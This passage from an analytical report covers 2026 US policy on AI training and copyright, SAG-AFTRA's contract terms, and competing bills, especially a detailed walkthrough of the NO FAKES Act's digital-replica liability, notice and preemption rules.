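- Using a replica to dub a performance into another language will require the actor's consent, for productions that begin filming on or after July 1, 2027.
- When a producer uses a replica that it did not make itself, such as one the actor supplied, it must pay at least the minimum daily rate.

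Some of these terms, such as the limits on scanning and access, go further than the framework's proposal, but they bind only producers who work under the contract. They would not help an actor whose voice a stranger cloned and posted online, so the union also needs legislation from Congress.

The union got much less on training. If a studio is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use, it must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". The studio does not have to pay the actors or get their consent, and it does not have to notify or meet the union if it licenses to an affiliate. In March the union had asked for "fair revenue shares" from licensing, but by May it had secured only a right to discuss them. It had won stronger terms in a contract with advertisers a year earlier.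 SAG-AFTRA announced that under that contract, performers' data "can't be used to train A.I. without consent".

The film and television contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual. *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026) reports that 91.42 percent voted in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent. In 2023, after a strike of nearly four months, SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33 percent in favor on a turnout of 38.15 percent. About 18 percent of eligible members therefore voted yes in 2026, compared with about 30 percent in 2023. They were also voting on annual raises and the merger of two pension plans, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms.

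## What creators objected to, and the bills that would have Congress decide

Few of the large creators' organizations attacked the framework directly, even those that want Congress to outlaw unlicensed training. Instead, they praised a rival discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn had released on March 18, 2026. Under her draft, training a model on copyrighted work without permission would not be fair use. A writers' group could endorse the draft without criticizing the president, even though the White House had asked Congress not to pass such a rule.

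### What writers, artists and musicians said

Direct criticism came mostly from less prominent commentators. On March 23, Christopher Wieduwilt, who writes for musicians at AI Musicpreneur, complained that the framework had "no licensing mandate, no opt-out, no compensation mechanism". On April 15, Ellis (2026) warned in *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators* that the proposed licensing system "could end up being a paper tiger". Ellis was writing for Newstex, a content-licensing company that would gain if AI developers had to pay.

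On March 20, Danielle Coffey, who heads the news publishers' group News/Media Alliance, welcomed the statement that publishers' rights deserve respect. But she said "the devil is in the details" and asked for firm rules on transparency and accountability.

Coffey was warmer about Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft. On April 22, Blackburn's office published Coffey's praise, along with that of other supporters, in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The Authors Guild urged Congress to advance the draft. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association said it would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". James Silverberg of the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, which distributes royalties to photographers and illustrators, applauded it for affirming that "creators must have control" over how AI systems use their works.

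Some of the support was weaker than the list suggests. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, said courts had "made clear" that creators must have protection from unlicensed training, but both judges who had ruled on training language models with books had found for the developers. Blackburn's office also listed the Motion Picture Association, which thanked her for her commitment to creators and innovation but did not endorse her rule on training. In March, the studios' group had called the courts the proper forum.

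A delegation of writers met eight Democrats and four Republicans in Congress on May 20 and 21, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Go to Washington*. They asked for laws requiring developers to obtain consent and disclose what they had already used. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued Anthropic, said there was "a short window of time" to protect property from big technology companies. The novelist Adriana Trigiani wanted a law "to cease theft of our intellectual property to train machines". The delegation spoke for the Guild, which had told the White House the previous October that it had over 17,000 writers as members (Authors Guild, 2025).

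Other creators had objected before the framework existed. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate hearing in July 2025 that when he found an AI system could generate storylines like his, he felt someone had "stolen" everything he had created, Giella reported. On February 26, 2026, the Graphic Artists Guild (2026) endorsed the CLEAR Act, a bill that would require companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

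The American Federation of Musicians directed its complaint at record labels. Before contract talks due to resume on November 3, 2026, the union demanded consent, credit and compensation when labels license performances to AI companies, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*. Tino Gagliardi, the union's president, said the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry".

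General critics of the framework had concerns beyond copyright. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), published on March 20, that the framework would "promote corporate interests over the public interest". The group was mainly worried about privacy and state safeguards, and gave copyright one sentence.

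### Did the White House prejudge the question?

The administration asked judges to decide whether training is lawful, but gave its own answer in the same sentence. The framework is a recommendation to Congress, so it doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit, and a judge who accepts the market dilution theory can still apply it. Wieduwilt was therefore wrong to think that the framework "explicitly protects" fair use for training.

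Creators have a better complaint, which is that the White House asked Congress, where authors have allies in both parties, not to influence the outcome, but did not ask the same of the Justice Department. Six months later, the department took the developers' side in court. The usual reply is that governments often tell judges what they think, and that authors and their supporters can file briefs too. Both points are true, but a private group's brief does not carry the standing of the United States. Neither point is a reason for Congress, which wrote section 107, to be the only branch without a say.

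The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, had made a different objection in an earlier post about AI companies' arguments for a "right to train". It argued that fair use is not "a standing permission slip" and that a court has to ask how the developer got its copies and what the model does with them. This point counts equally against the White House's unqualified belief that training is lawful and Blackburn's draft, which is just as unqualified in the other direction.

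### What waiting costs, and who can afford to sue

Developers can keep selling models they have already trained while the appeals continue. The Trichordist compares a trained model to a baked cake, since the eggs can't be taken back out. Researchers can reduce a particular recording's influence on a model, but no accepted method yet guarantees that every trace is gone from the largest music models. A developer that loses its case in a few years may by then have earned money from the model, and may have to retrain it to comply fully with an order to remove a work.

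A copyright owner generally has three years to sue after a claim arises, so an author who waits for the Supreme Court to rule may be too late, unless a pending class action has preserved her claim.

Still, waiting could be expensive for developers, who may owe damages for everything they copied. The sum can be very large, as Anthropic found with its pirated library. A new statute might also do less about past training than its supporters hope, since courts presume that a law does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly says so. If Congress passed Blackburn's rule without making it retroactive, established companies could argue that it did not cover the models they had already trained, while a new competitor would need licenses from the start. Authors probably have to rely on the courts to address past training, whatever Congress does.

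Lawsuits are also expensive. Helienne Lindvall, a songwriter who leads the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, said in a 2026 speech that licensing "shouldn't only be available to those with the muscle to sue". She was speaking about European law. In the United States, class actions partly solve this problem, and three writers obtained the Anthropic settlement for their whole class. But a class action works best when everyone has suffered much the same wrong. Judge Chhabria expected market dilution to hurt some kinds of authors much more than others, which would make a group claim harder to bring. Novelists may therefore have to sue separately, at their own expense, to prove the theory that offers them the most.

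Supporters of fair use doubt that stronger copyright would help individual creators. *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and dated August 31, argues that using copyright to lock in "existing gatekeepers" helps neither the public nor individual artists. The musicians' dispute with their labels gives this argument some support, because the labels can be paid for AI licenses while session players must bargain for a share. The argument fits books less well, because Meta found when it tried to license them that authors generally held the training rights themselves.

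On October 30, McSherry and Noble (2026) added in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that the lawsuits affect researchers, journalists, people with disabilities and many others who are not parties to them. This is a serious objection to a blanket rule against training. It has less force against a lawsuit over one commercial model, because a judge can rule against that model without restricting a research project.

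### Would AI companies have a reason to pay?

Ellis objects that AI developers could ignore the licensing proposal. Congress would let authors bargain as a group but would not say when a developer needs a license. He asks why a company would go through the extra trouble if it can get the material some other way. He thinks the system needs penalties for companies that don't comply.

Developers pay for some things they can't get through fair use, such as prompt access to new articles, but a novelist whose books are easy to buy secondhand has little like that to sell.

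A penalty also requires a legal duty, which Congress could create in two ways. It could adopt a compulsory license, which would let a developer use any work for a set fee. Authors would be paid but could not refuse, although consent is the first thing most of them ask for. Or Congress could forbid unlicensed training and leave the parties to agree on a price. Israelite favors the second approach and praised Blackburn for leaving room for "market-based solutions". The power to refuse gives owners something to sell, which is why disputes over licensing keep returning to fair use.

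Wieduwilt also criticized the lack of an opt-out, but that may matter less. Lindvall said that opting out is practically impossible for a songwriter who works with co-writers, publishers and labels, and that she would have no way of knowing whether anyone had respected her opt-out.

### Would preemption take away state protections?

Wieduwilt warned that federal preemption could override protections for musicians in California, New York and other states, some of which were considering laws that would require consent for training. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, the White House says state laws must not "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". That wording is broad enough for a developer to invoke it against almost any law that makes training more expensive.

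The training bills may have been vulnerable anyway. The Copyright Act already displaces state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and a right to forbid copying a book for training looks a lot like such a right. Musicians would lose more if Congress displaced state laws that do something copyright does not, such as those on voice replicas. EPIC noted that the framework's exceptions do not mention state AI laws passed in response to new risks. The law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear whether the White House also meant to block lawsuits against developers over what other people do with their models.

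The Foundation for American Innovation argues the other side in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (March 26, 2026), which describes a consensus that there should be "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". Under that principle, a singer would lose her state's rules only when Congress replaced them. But this works only if Congress passes preemption and the national framework together, and the White House recommended preemption more firmly than it recommended a replica law.

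### Senator Blackburn's answer

Blackburn presented her draft bill, the nearly 300-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as a way to write Trump's December 2025 executive order into law. In April she said it would also accomplish the framework's goals, but on AI training it would do the opposite of what the White House asked.

| | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lawful in the administration's view; the courts should decide | Not fair use without permission |
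| Training records | Not mentioned | Copyright owners can subpoena them |
| Licensing | Congress should consider group bargaining, but not say whether developers need a license | Developers need permission |
| Replicas | Congress should consider a law on distribution and commercial use | Liability for distributors, and for platforms that knowingly host unauthorized replicas |
| State laws | Override those that impose undue burdens, with exceptions | Replace them with one federal rulebook |

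Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the draft "makes clear" that copying works without authorization to train, fine-tune or develop AI is not fair use. The phrase implies that the law already forbids such copying. This matters for pending lawsuits, because a developer could otherwise argue that Congress would not need to ban something already illegal.

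Section 1501 of the draft would amend section 107 to say that unauthorized use of copyrighted works for training "shall not constitute fair use", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), published on April 9. A judge would no longer weigh the four factors. The nonprofit that trains a model for medical research, which Chhabria thought might well win, would be in the same position as a company selling machine-written novels. Blackburn's office mentions no exception for research.

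The foundation is even more critical of a clause on outputs, and with good reason. To prove infringement today, an author normally has to show that the new work is substantially similar to the protected expression in the old one. Under the draft, any AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works would infringe. The draft does not define "derives from", and in one sense everything a language model writes derives from its training data.

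Read literally, the draft would let the romance novelist from the earlier example sue over machine-written romances that took none of her sentences or characters, which neither California judge would have allowed. Someone who wrote a gardening guide in the same training data could also sue over those romances, and perhaps over a machine-written business letter. The foundation concludes that the clause would make virtually every major model on the market illegal. A court might avoid that result, because the Copyright Act already defines a derivative work as one "based upon" an earlier work, and judges have not taken those words to cover every influence. But it would be odd to pass the clause in the hope that judges will narrow it, and Congress could drop it without weakening the rule on training.

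The foundation also thinks that requiring licenses for all copyrighted training material is incompatible with a thriving American AI industry. This is harder to assess. Chhabria thought companies that expected such large revenues could pay, but a developer also has to find the owners of millions of works. The White House suggested group bargaining to make that easier, but declined to say whether anyone needs a license. Blackburn would require the license, but her office's summary contains no system for granting licenses in bulk. For someone who wants developers to pay, the two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

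Blackburn's draft and the framework are much closer on replicas. The draft includes the NO FAKES Act, which supplies details that the White House left to Congress, such as when a platform is liable for what its users upload.

They also agree that one federal standard should replace many state ones. The Recording Academy told its members in *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* that the draft would prohibit states from regulating AI outside that standard. Blackburn had criticized other Republicans, though, for trying to limit state regulation without a federal law, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). She was then running for governor of Tennessee, whose replica law is the broadest in the country. Her draft would also restrict the states, but it would give performers a federal right in the same bill. In June other members of Congress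 were still negotiating over preemption.

### The TRAIN Act: finding out what a developer used

An author who suspects that a developer trained on her book often has no way to check. The TRAIN Act (Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act) would let her demand the developer's training records. Senators Peter Welch, Blackburn, Adam Schiff and Josh Hawley, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced it in 2025. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026.

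Blackburn's draft includes the same procedure. According to her office, authors can get a subpoena for a developer's records if they swear that they believe in good faith that the developer used their work, and that they want the records to protect their rights. They do not have to file a lawsuit first, because the procedure is meant to help authors who may not know whether they have a case.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that an author would in effect certify her own request for a subpoena. Copyright owners can already use a subpoena to identify an anonymous person who posted their work online, and critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have documented abuse of that process. The new subpoena would go further, giving them access to a company's proprietary records. An AI company that owns a few articles could conceivably use it to study a rival's dataset, even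 though it would have to swear to a proper purpose.

But a stricter test would defeat the bill's purpose, because the evidence an author would need to meet it is in the records she is requesting. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the developer to disclose only whether it used the works she names. Or it could pass the CLEAR Act, which would require developers to file public notices of the works they used, so fewer authors would need a subpoena.

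The TRAIN Act probably would not conflict with the White House's request because, like other disclosure laws, it would leave judges to decide fair use using the same four factors.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: a right to sue without consent

In July 2025, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. The bill would make a company liable for training a model on someone's copyrighted work or personal data without explicit consent, and would let that person sue in federal court. Publishers Weekly reported that it also supports class actions, which would spread the cost of suing.

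Blackburn's draft would change the fair use defense, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a separate claim based on lack of consent, to which fair use is not an obvious defense. The romance novelist could lose her copyright case before Judge Alsup and still win a claim under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, without having to prove that machine-written books had reduced her sales.

The bill would breach the White House framework in substance, if not quite in its wording. A lawyer could argue that it respects the White House's request, since judges could still decide whether training is fair use. But their ruling would hardly matter if the developer had to pay either way. The bill would also decide when developers need permission, which the White House specifically asked Congress to leave out of any licensing law.

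*Fair use or free ride*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted an "uphill climb" for the bill because its right to sue could expose developers to extensive private litigation at a time when deregulation dominated the debate.

### The COPIED Act: labels that travel with a work

The COPIED Act (the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act) is about provenance information, a machine-readable record of where digital content came from. Senators Maria Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced it in April 2025. Its supporters included SAG-AFTRA, songwriters' groups, and the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, according to *2025 Developments* (2025), a survey in the Journal of the Copyright Society.

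Blackburn also copied its main provisions into her draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for provenance records, watermarks and the detection of synthetic content. Companies that offer AI tools for creative or journalistic work would have to let owners attach a provenance record, and nobody could remove it. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

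The COPIED Act would also bar developers from knowingly training on labeled content without the owner's consent, and it would let the owner sue. A photographer or a news site could protect new work by labeling it. A novelist would gain less, because a developer can buy her paperback and scan it, and paper carries no machine-readable record. Labels added now would not affect copies that developers collected years ago.

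The rules on standards and labels would not conflict with the framework's request, but the training ban would conflict with it for the works the ban covers, for the same reason the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Would it breach the request to stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, directly |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted | Yes, in substance |
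| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted | Only the ban on training |
| TRAIN Act | Introduced in both chambers, not enacted | Probably not |

The three introduced bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Giella reported in late November that the next Congress might be the first to take up comprehensive AI copyright legislation. Its options include voluntary collective licensing, compulsory licenses, an opt-out system for creators, and leaving the matter to the courts.

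## The NO FAKES Act and the effort to pass a federal likeness law, 2025 to December 2026

The NO FAKES Act got further in 2026 than any of the bills on AI training. It would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and it settles most of the questions the White House left open when it suggested that Congress consider such a law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. In September, one senator who had let the bill through committee blocked it in the full Senate by objecting to a request to pass it by unanimous consent.

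### Four versions in three years

The 2026 NO FAKES Act is the fourth version. Its sponsors released a discussion draft in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). On May 20, 2026, two months after the framework, Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced S. 4591. Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8915. The Senate bill has eight sponsors from each party, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

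In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office described the changes from the 2025 bill. The sponsors added an exemption for libraries and research and a counter-notice that people can use to contest the removal of something they posted. They also adjusted the rules for music streaming.

The Judiciary Committee then replaced the whole text. Its version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is the one now pending.

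### What the right covers, and for how long

The right would belong to every individual, famous or not. It would cover a "digital replica", which the bill defines as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition applies only if the person did not perform in the work, or if someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of a real performance. It excludes human impersonators, crude cartoons, and ordinary remixing or remastering that the copyright owner has authorized. The bill does not protect the "other identifiable attributes" that the White House had suggested including, so a comedian would get no right over a catchphrase.

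Living people could license the right but not sell it. The committee added that they could not lose it through bankruptcy or a court order, so an actor's creditors could not take control of his likeness.

After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had made authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The heirs of a private person, such as a schoolteacher, would probably lose the right after the first ten years. The committee made renewal much easier by counting the commercial availability of an old recording or film as public use. The heirs of a singer whose albums are still on sale could probably keep the right for the full 70 years just by filing a notice with the Copyright Office for each renewal.

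A license from a living adult could last no more than ten years. It would have to be in writing, carry the person's own signature, and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. The version introduced in May would have let a representative sign, but the committee removed that option. A minor's license would end after five years or at age 18, whichever came first, and a court would have to approve it. None of these limits would apply where a union contract addresses digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA has such contracts, which helps explain why it wants the bill passed.

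### Who would be liable

The bill would prohibit making an unauthorized replica available to the public, for example by posting, broadcasting or selling it. It would also prohibit supplying a product or service for making unauthorized replicas of particular people.

Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the bill as also covering people who "produce" a replica, but the bill's text does not cover production alone. Someone who clones a singer's voice at home and then deletes the file would not violate it. A producer who privately plays a track made with the cloned voice to a record company probably wouldn't either, although the White House's suggested rule on "commercial use" might cover him. A film extra whose scan is stored in a studio's archive would have no claim until the studio released something made from it.

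Most defendants are liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Websites that host other people's uploads are liable only if they have received a proper notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one.

Under the NO FAKES Act, the person whose voice or likeness is used can sue, and so can a record label that has an exclusive contract with the recording artist. The minimum award depends on the defendant.

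| Defendant | Minimum award for each work that contains the replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to meet its duties | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 |

If the plaintiff's actual losses plus the defendant's profits come to more, the plaintiff can claim that amount instead. A court can add punitive damages for willful violations. A winning plaintiff always recovers legal fees, but a winning defendant recovers them only if the suit was in bad faith.

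S. 4591 would also stop platforms from using Section 230 of the Communications Act as a defense against replica claims. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law, and the bill would place the replica right within that exception.

### A cloned voice in an advertisement

Suppose a mattress company feeds an actor's audiobooks into a voice-cloning program, has the cloned voice praise its mattresses, and uploads the advertisement to a video-sharing site.

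The company is liable because it knew that the actor had not agreed. It owes him at least $25,000 for the advertisement. If he could normally charge $200,000 for an endorsement, he would ask for that instead, along with any further profits the company made from using his voice. A caption saying that the voice is AI-generated would be no defense. If an advertising agency had made the clip and convincingly assured the company that the actor had consented, the company would not have the knowledge required for liability, and it could avoid becoming liable by taking the advertisement down as soon as it learned the truth.

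The maker of the cloning program is probably not liable. The bill protects general-purpose tools, even though some customers will misuse them. The maker would be liable only if it had designed the program primarily to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, if the program had little other commercial use, or if the maker had promoted it for that purpose. A program that can imitate any voice from a short sample meets none of these conditions. If the maker had instead sold a program as a generator of this actor's voice, it would be liable and, if a company, would owe at least $25,000 for the product.

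The video site has no obligation to the actor until he sends it a notice. He must identify himself and the clip in the notice, and sign a statement that he believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The site must then take the clip down as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and tell both him and the mattress company about the removal. It must also create or choose a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies the file, and remove any matching copies that people upload later.

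If the site does all this, a safe harbor protects it from liability. If it ignores him, the amount it owes depends on its general conduct. A site that had made a good-faith effort to carry out its duties under the bill would owe at least $25,000. One that had not would owe $5,000 per display, reaching the $750,000 limit after 150 displays, which a moderately popular video could pass within minutes.

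### The same voice in a satirical video

Suppose the actor campaigns against private jets, and a comedian uses the same program to make a video in which he sends one to collect a sandwich. She used his voice without permission, but she would have a good chance of winning in court because the bill excludes replicas used "consistent with the public interest" in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. The toolmaker's position is the same as before.

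The platform is in a harder position if the actor sends it a notice anyway. It can leave the video up, and if a court later agrees that it is satire, nobody is liable. But if the court disagrees, the platform owes at least $25,000 and the actor's legal fees. The bill limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed that the clip was not a digital replica, but that doesn't help here, because the clip obviously is one and the only question is whether it is satire. Since the platform owes the comedian nothing for removing a lawful video, its lawyers would probably advise it to remove hers.

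The satirist could send a counter-notice, but it would have to meet stricter requirements than the actor's notice. He can sign electronically, while she must sign by hand, in person, before a notary. She must also state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, give contact details that the platform passes on to him, and agree that he can sue her in federal court. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to reveal her identity. Even if she sent no counter-notice, the actor might learn who she is, because the bill lets him get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's approval, by swearing that he wants the information to protect his rights.

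The platform may then restore the video, but it does not have to, and it must wait at least 14 days. It cannot restore the video if the actor has sued by then. The delay matters more for time-sensitive videos. If satire of a candidate were posted ten days before an election and then taken down, voters would not see it again before they voted.

The bill does discourage false complaints. Someone who knowingly misrepresents that a replica is unlawful owes $25,000 per notice or the victim's losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. The bill treats a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation, so the actor could not avoid liability by saying that he never thought about satire. But he would owe her nothing if he watched the video, thought about it, and sincerely concluded that it was cruel and not satirical.

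### Does the bill meet the framework's conditions?

The White House asked for clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other expressive works that the First Amendment protects. S. 4591 exempts the three named categories. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. Fleeting uses and advertisements for exempt works are also exempt. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

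The documentary exception is fairly clear, because a filmmaker can ask whether viewers might mistake the replica for a real recording and, if so, label it. The satire exception is less clear, because the bill does not define "bona fide" or explain what the public interest requires. A court could read those words as allowing it to judge the merit of a joke.

The bill also has no general exception for other protected expression. It mentions the First Amendment only in a narrow clause on music in films. For example, a short film might use a digital replica of a movie star to play a ghost who haunts a supermarket. The film might well be constitutionally protected, but it isn't news, biography or obviously satire, so none of the exceptions fits. The director could still raise the Constitution in court, and the counter-notice form allows for "any other valid legal defense". But a platform's moderator,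 with a few minutes to decide whether to remove the film, would find no exception in the bill that justifies leaving it up.

The White House also asked Congress to stop people from using a replica law to stifle speech online. The penalties for false notices are a serious attempt to do this, but they don't change the platform's incentive to remove material before checking the notice. Two modest changes would help. Congress could extend the provision on honest mistakes to platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies, and it could let uploaders sign counter-notices electronically, as complainants can already sign their notices.

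### Monitoring, small platforms and long licenses

The NO FAKES Act expressly creates no duty to look for replicas, except under its removal rules. Those rules include fingerprint matching, so a video site that has received a valid notice would in practice have to compare new uploads with the file it removed. It would not have to search for replicas that nobody has complained about. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) therefore exaggerated when it warned that platforms would have to "monitor all AI-generated likeness content".

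Fingerprint matching can miss copies or catch lawful uses. The bill defines a fingerprint as a code unique enough that it is "effectively certain" not to match different material. A code this strict will miss a copy that someone has cropped or slowed down. A looser one will catch more copies, but may also catch a news program that replays the clip to discuss it, because a fingerprint identifies a recording but not the reason for showing it. The program's producers would also need the notary, even though their use would be lawful.

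Small platforms have more reason to worry about cost. The bill has no exemption based on size, so a hobbyists' video forum has the same basic duties as YouTube. Within 90 days of the law taking effect or of opening, the forum must register an agent to receive notices. A forum that doesn't is presumed not to have tried in good faith to comply, which exposes it to the $750,000 maximum. The phrase "technologically and practically feasible for that provider" gives a forum run by two volunteers some room to act slowly, but they would probably have to pay for legal advice on how much time they have.

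The consumer group Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubt that the bill's speech exceptions are adequate, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). They have also raised concerns about "click-wrap" licensing of replicas, in which people agree to terms by clicking a button. The bill requires a signed document, but American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so an app might get a valid ten-year license from a user who clicked through a screen describing the intended uses.

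Ten years is also a long time for an actor at the start of a career, who may accept whatever a studio offers. The bill does not require that a lawyer or union represent the actor, and it does not stop the parties from signing another license when the first expires. A company could keep using a finished work after the license expires, if the license allowed it. The rules apply only to contracts signed after the bill becomes law, so a company that expected it to pass could sign broader licenses beforehand.

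Even so, the bill would leave many performers better off. Outside states such as California, an actor may have no specific protection against a vague and perpetual replica clause. The bill would make such a clause invalid unless a union contract governed it. The objection is to how much protection the bill gives, and a shorter limit would answer most of it.

The sponsors have replied mainly in general terms. Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office said the bill would protect people from exploitation and fraud "while preserving innovation, responsible AI development, and First Amendment protections". Blackburn has presented it as a way to fight online scams. The bill would help a celebrity remove a fake investment video, but probably would not cover a criminal who clones a child's voice to call the child's grandmother, because a private call does not make the replica available to the public.

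The committee's amendment did fix one problem. Without it, a studio that used AI to invent a character could have faced a claim from any stranger who resembled it. Under the amendment, the creator is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either is not publicly known or has a likeness without commercial value.

### What would happen to state laws

S. 4591 would displace state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", such as songs and films, but it would preserve state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's replica laws, both from 2024, would therefore survive, along with the older right of publicity. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

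New York extended its law on dead performers to sound recordings in December 2025, after the cutoff, so heirs would probably lose that part of their state claim and have to rely on the federal right. The state's disclosure rule for advertisements looks safer, because it concerns what advertisers must tell the public, not anyone's right over a likeness.

The compromise protects the people who already have the strongest state rights, but it gives up most of the uniformity that the Motion Picture Association wanted. A national streaming service would have to follow both the federal law and Tennessee's, while a state that had not acted by 2025 could no longer pass an equivalent law for songs and films. The cutoff date is also becoming harder to justify, because it already excluded more than a year of state legislation when the sponsors introduced the bill in May 2026.

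### The June 2026 talks over state AI laws

In June the White House offered to support the NO FAKES Act as part of a trade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that the administration was negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would override some state AI laws. In return, the administration would back her bill, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and age-verification requirements. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also listed the App Store Accountability Act.

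Under the framework, performers might have lost state protection without gaining a federal right. A single package would have prevented that, but it might not have helped authors, since the Axios report does not mention the ban on unlicensed training that was in Blackburn's March draft.

Accounts differ on how far the package would preempt state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that it would block state AI regulation for three years. This appears to be a mistake, because Stan was relying on Axios, which had attributed the three-year term to the separate House proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. GovTech had also attributed it to that proposal. Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios that her package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". According to the James Madison Institute,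 a think tank in Florida, her office called it "subject-matter" preemption, which suggests that states would lose power only over the subjects the federal law covered.

The institute wanted relief from state AI rules but still opposed the trade, calling it "a Pyrrhic victory" because it thought the bills in the package would restrict online speech. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) also urged Congress to handle the subjects separately. Children's advocates disliked the deal because they did not want to lose state laws.

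By June 24 the talks were in trouble, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). White House officials disagreed about how much state law to override. The House had also produced its own children's safety bill, which lacked the "duty of care" that Blackburn considered essential, a requirement that platforms take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scrolling. By joining the packages, Blackburn had gained a possible endorsement from the president, but she had also made the fairly popular likeness bill depend on two much harder arguments that were not about voices or faces.

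On July 20, Trump discussed the package in the Oval Office with Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that the president did not endorse it. The two chambers then had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

Cruz later described what he had told Trump. PolitiQuote's *I don't see a path that [No Fakes] actually gets to pass* presents the remark as about the NO FAKES Act, but the site inserted the bill's name in brackets. Cruz said he did not know of "a single Democrat supporting this bill". Eight Democrats sponsor the NO FAKES Act, so he must have meant the package, which would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

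### The committee vote and the objection on the floor

The bill made more progress on its own. On June 18, while the talks continued, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by unanimous voice vote. RIAA (2026), the record labels' association, announced the vote under a heading claiming that the White House framework supported the bill. The framework recommends considering this kind of law but doesn't name the bill.

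Support for the bill was weaker than the unanimous voice vote suggested. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), three Republicans, Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Cruz, raised First Amendment concerns at the meeting. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, pointed to the obligations the bill places on platforms. A voice vote lets senators with doubts advance a bill without recording a position and save their objections for the floor.

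Cruz blocked the bill on September 30, when Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids debate and a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying an account in Politico, reports that Cruz thought the bill was not ready and asked whether it might reach satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-generated images and videos that Trump regularly shares. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object."

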